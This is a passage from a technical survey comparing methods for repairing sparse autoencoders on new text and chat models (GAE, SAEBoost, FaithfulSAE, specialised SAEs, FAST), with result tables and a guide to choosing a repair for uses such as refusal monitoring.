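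### Better scores on small problems

Lim and colleagues report the size of the change in loss and an ablation score. To get the ablation score, they compare the model's raw score for a target token with the full reconstruction ($\ell_{\text{full}}$), after removing the 32 most important latents ($\ell_{-32}$), and after removing all of them ($\ell_{\text{none}}$):

$$\text{ablation score} = \frac{\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{-32}}{|\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{none}}|}$$

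They treat a higher score as better because removing latents that matter should have a large effect. The table lists the ablation score, then the change in loss in nats, for SAEs on the HaluEval prompts.

| Repair | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1.4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.134; 0.0406 | 1.425; 0.0252 | 0.7892; 0.0652 |
| Fine-tuning on the new text | 1.155; 0.0218 | 1.880; 0.0174 | 0.7913; 0.0609 |
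| Retraining on the new text | 1.276; 0.0300 | 1.855; 0.0209 | Not tested |
| SAEBoost | 1.243; 0.0448 | 1.830; 0.0166 | 0.7902; 0.0631 |
| FaithfulSAE | 1.082; 0.0278 | 1.678; 0.0514 | Not tested |
| GAE | 1.303; 0.0017 | 1.885; 0.0163 | 0.7936; 0.0602 |

GAE had the smallest change in loss in all six comparisons of GPT-2 and Pythia SAEs across the three kinds of text, and the highest ablation score in five. It performed comparably to full retraining while using little compute.

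But measured by loss, there was little to repair. The unrepaired GPT-2 SAE changes the loss by 0.041 nats, or about 4% of the typical probability of the correct token, and GAE reduces this to 0.2%. On Llama, GAE improves the loss by 0.005 nats, or half a percent. By comparison, the Mistral base SAE raised the chat model's loss by 0.10 nats even though it transferred successfully. The small differences on Llama could be noise, because Lim and colleagues trained with only one random seed and give no error bars for these scores.

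The ablation score is harder to interpret. It compares the SAE's reconstruction with reduced versions of itself, so a decoder could raise the score by exaggerating the influence of its top latents. An ablation score above 1 means that removing 32 latents lowers the token's score by more than removing all of them does. It isn't obvious why 1.885 should indicate a more faithful account of the model than 1.425.

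GAE also had an advantage in tuning. Lim and colleagues chose its settings separately for each kind of text by monitoring these same two measures on held-out prompts, while the retrained SAEs kept their original settings. The final test used different prompts, so GAE's settings weren't fitted to it.

### Closing the gap completely made things worse

Lim and colleagues tested whether closing the gap would fix the problem, using the GPT-2 transcoder and HaluEval prompts. Rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but the ablation score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting without rotation left a gap of 5.88 but raised the score to 0.85 and cut the change in loss from 0.0473 to 0.0058. Doing both left a gap of 1.59, with a score of 0.96 and a change in loss of 0.0014.

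The decoder with no gap had the worst ablation score, and the refit accounts for most of the improvement in loss. This is probably because the "rotation" also deletes everything in the decoder outside the $r$ directions it keeps. In this test $r$ was 32, so all 24,576 latents were limited to 32 of the 768 dimensions.

Rotation can work when it deletes less. For the GPT-2 SAEs, Lim and colleagues used rotation alone on all three kinds of text, with $r = 512$. But the gap explains the SAEs' problems less well than the transcoders'. At $r = 64$, the largest possible gap is 11.31. The GPT-2 SAE's gap was already 9.76 on its original text and rose to 10.98 on financial filings, while the transcoder's rose from 5.89 to 9.79. The first bound assumes that the dictionary's favoured subspace matches the active subspace of the original text, which is far from true for the SAEs. This may be because the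 favoured subspace weights all latents equally, including those that are almost never active, while common, strong features dominate the active subspace.

GAE also raised the ablation score on text from the same source as the SAE's training data, for example from 1.438 to 1.508 for the Pythia SAE. Some of its benefit therefore comes from fitting the decoder more closely to a sample, not from correcting a distribution shift.

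### What a frozen encoder can't add

The decoder's only input is the list of latent activities. If the encoder produces the same list for two activations, any decoder will reconstruct them identically, so GAE can't make an SAE detect a concept it has missed.

Refitting can even hide the problem. For example, the Pile SAE had a latent for newlines in chemistry text that was also more active on harmful requests to Qwen. Refitting could turn its direction towards refusal, which would improve the reconstruction, but the latent would still activate on harmless chemistry text.

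A rare latent may never be active in the sample of 2,000 activations. If so, the reconstruction term in step 4 doesn't depend on its direction, and the two penalties leave the latent with its rotated direction, which lies in a subspace of only $r$ dimensions ($r$ is 4 in some of the published settings). A small sample of ordinary text will contain few of the rare concepts that matter most for safety, so the latents for those concepts are the most likely to have their directions distorted.

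Lim and colleagues tracked three latents each for nationalities, first names and professions to check whether they kept their effects. On new HaluEval prompts, 93–96% of the effects on related words kept the same sign. These subjects are common in HaluEval, so the check doesn't cover latents missing from the sample. When using GAE, it is worth keeping the original decoder for steering and for work on the original text. Storing both decoders is easy because they share an encoder.

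### SAEBoost: a second SAE for the first one's error

An SAE needs new latents to add concepts. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) leave the original SAE unchanged and train a small second SAE, the booster, to predict the original's error $e = x - \hat x$ on the new text. The booster takes the activation $x$ as input, and its output $\hat e$ is added to the original reconstruction to give $\hat x + \hat e$. The booster has no decoder bias, so its output is zero unless one of its latents is active.

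They tested this on the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each booster had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and was trained on 1 billion tokens. The table shows the share of variance explained for Qwen, with full fine-tuning of the original SAE for comparison.

| New text | Original SAE | With booster | Fully fine-tuned SAE | Fully fine-tuned SAE on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
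| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.837 | 0.448 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.829 | 0.517 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.850 | 0.515 |

The original SAE explained 0.719 of the variance on general web text, and with a booster added it still explained at least 0.717. Full fine-tuning gave the best scores on the new text but made the SAE much worse on general text, where it also used many more latents.

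These failures were much larger than the ones Lim and colleagues tried to repair. On Russian, the booster lowered Qwen's loss by 2.66 nats, raising the typical probability of the correct token about 14-fold. Lim and colleagues also trained their boosters on only 100 million tokens. Koriagin and colleagues found that boosters trained on fewer tokens than that could cut explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and that the effect became minimal only beyond 200 million tokens. Too little training may therefore partly explain SAEBoost's weaker results in the later comparison.

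Freezing the old latents matters more than using a separate network. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 new latents to the original SAE and trained only those, the extended SAE did almost as well as the separate network on general text and slightly better on Russian (0.741), although it used 71 latents per token on Russian instead of 62.

The new latents seem to represent new concepts. For example, one responds to hydrogen in chemistry, while the original SAE's most similar latent responds to personal relationships. A language model also predicted latents' activity from their descriptions somewhat better for the chemistry booster than for the original SAE, though each was tested on its own kind of text.

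A booster can't stop an existing latent from activating wrongly. If a latent for apologies activates on every template marker, the booster may learn to cancel the latent's contribution to the reconstruction, but a monitor that relies on that latent will still raise false alarms.

### FaithfulSAE: training on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaithfulSAE* that web text can be unfamiliar to the language model itself, which may lead an SAE to learn latents that reflect the dataset instead of the model. To avoid this, they give the model only a start-of-text marker, let it generate about 100 million tokens, and train a new SAE on that text.

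Cho and colleagues counted a latent as "fake" if it was active on more than 10% of random token sequences. Training on self-generated text produced a smaller share of fake latents than training on web text in five of seven models. Classifiers built on the resulting SAEs did best in 12 of 18 comparisons. But these SAEs were less consistent between random seeds than SAEs trained on the Pile in all five models tested for this.

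Self-generated text can also be narrow. For Gemma 2B, the first words of the generated passages covered only 0.4% of the model's vocabulary. A model given no prompt will seldom write about a rare subject, and will even more rarely write a harmful request followed by a refusal. An SAE trained on such text could closely match the model's usual output and still fail to capture refusal.

Cho and colleagues tested no instruction-tuned models. A chat model needs user prompts to produce typical replies, which the Gemma Scope 2 recipe supplies. The choice of prompts determines which behaviours appear in the SAE's training data. In the comparison by Lim and colleagues, FaithfulSAE was trained without the new text, so its modest results are unsurprising.

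### Specialised SAEs: starting from a few examples

When a user has only a handful of examples of the missing concept, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, use them to search a large text collection for similar passages, then fine-tune an existing SAE on the results. In their physics test, they expanded 9,200 tokens of examples into 13.9 million tokens of web text and fine-tuned an SAE for the first Gemma 2B model. At the same sparsity, the language model predicted physics text better with this SAE in place than with one fine-tuned on the whole collection. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by shared words, especially when the test text had a different format from the examples. Training repeatedly on the original examples improved results on similar text but worsened them on the other format, probably because the SAE adapted to the examples' style.

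They also tried to make training pay more attention to rare concepts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and tilted training replaces the average with

$$\widetilde{\mathcal L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\,t\,\mathcal L_i}\right)$$

where $\mathcal L_i$ is the SAE's loss on activation $i$. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and for very large $t$ it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose nine activations have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 5. The average is 1.4, and the tenth activation gets 10% of the weight in each training step. At $t = 1$, the tilted loss is about 2.9, and the tenth activation gets 86% of the weight.

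In a tiny model trained on children's stories, tilting the loss reduced the largest errors but slightly raised the average error. It also produced broader latents, which are better for detecting rare concepts but give less precise control. Tilting could backfire on a chat model because the huge errors on outlier tokens would dominate a strongly tilted loss, unless the user removed or rescaled those tokens first.

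The most practical test used a classifier that relied on gender to distinguish professors from nurses, because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Muhamed and colleagues removed the latents most responsible for the gender bias. Accuracy for the worst-affected group was then 76.0% with ordinary SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. The specialised SAEs were trained with ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain came from the choice of text rather than from tilting. Retraining the classifier afterwards nearly removed the difference, with accuracy at 89.0% for ordinary SAEs and 89.5% for specialised ones.

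Lim and colleagues tested only the tilted loss, on the original training text and without the search for relevant passages, so its mixed results are weak evidence about specialised SAEs as a whole. This method fine-tunes the entire SAE, so it could cause the kind of forgetting that Koriagin and colleagues measured, although it uses far less training.

### FAST: keeping conversations whole

The last method is designed for chat models. SAE training usually joins documents and cuts the result into equal blocks. A block can begin in the middle of one conversation and continue into another, and the model's attention then mixes unrelated text into the activations. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), which puts each conversation into the model's chat template and processes it separately.

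The experiment compared FAST with two SAEs trained on blocks of text, one using the Pile and the other using the same conversations as FAST. All three trained on about 41 million tokens. The comparison separates the benefit of using conversations from the benefit of keeping them whole.

| Training method | Relative error on special tokens, Qwen2.5-7B chat | Latents with a clear pattern, Llama 3.2 3B chat |
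|---|---|---|
| Blocks of the Pile | 23 | 7.0% |
| Blocks of conversation | 1.8 | 10.2% |
| Whole conversations (FAST) | 1 | 21.1% |

The error column converts the published logarithmic scores into multiples of FAST's error. Special tokens include the chat template's markers. Most of the improvement on these tokens came from changing the training text, which fits the Qwen refusal study, but keeping conversations whole improved interpretability more than changing the text did. GPT-4o judged each latent's pattern from its five most activating passages.

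FAST also allowed passages of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the blocks, but this didn't explain its advantage. When FAST was also limited to 2,048 tokens, its error on special tokens in Llama 3.1 8B was still about a sixth of that of the SAE trained on blocks of conversation. About 97% of the training conversations fitted within 2,048 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about very long ones.

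Li and colleagues evaluated the SAEs on held-out conversations from the same collection as the training data, which favours FAST. SAEs trained with FAST probably perform worse on web text, as did the Qwen SAE that Kissane and colleagues trained on conversations. An SAE trained from scratch needs new labels. Starting from a finished SAE, as DeepMind's recipes for Gemma do, would make it easier to trace the old labels to features in the new SAE.

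### Choosing a repair

The first step is to find out whether the SAE lacks a concept or only reconstructs it badly, by refitting the decoder on labelled examples of the concept and inspecting the latents that distinguish them. If these latents also activate on unrelated text, the SAE needs new latents or a new encoder, even if the refit lowered the reconstruction error.

| Failure | Repair to try first | Main risk |
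|---|---|---|
| The chat model's weights have moved activations slightly, or its outlier tokens reconstruct badly | Brief fine-tuning on the chat model's activations, as with 5 million tokens for Mistral | Old labels may no longer fit |
| The right latents are active, but the reconstruction is inaccurate | Refitting the decoder, with GAE or plain regression | Distorted directions for latents missing from the sample |
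| The SAE lacks a whole subject or language, and plenty of text is available | SAEBoost | Damage to general text if the booster has too little training |
| The SAE lacks a rare concept, and only a few examples are available | A specialised SAE | Overfitting to the examples and forgetting other concepts |
| Template tokens and replies reconstruct badly | Fine-tuning on whole conversations in the chat template | Worse reconstruction of web text |
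| The SAE collapses on ordinary text, as on Gemma v1 2B | A new SAE trained on the target model | The full cost of training and labelling |

A booster trained on whole conversations looks like a promising way to add a missing refusal latent. It would use the training text that worked for Qwen and leave the original SAE frozen, so the old latents would keep their activity and directions. Koriagin and colleagues tested boosters only on base models, so this still needs an experiment on a chat model, with enough harmful requests in the training text for a refusal latent to be worth learning.

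Repairing an SAE for new jailbreaks is harder, because the text to train on doesn't exist yet. Fine-tuning on conversations didn't make DeepMind's sparse probes perform as well as a linear probe, so a monitor for harmful requests should keep a probe on the raw activations, however its builders repair the SAE.
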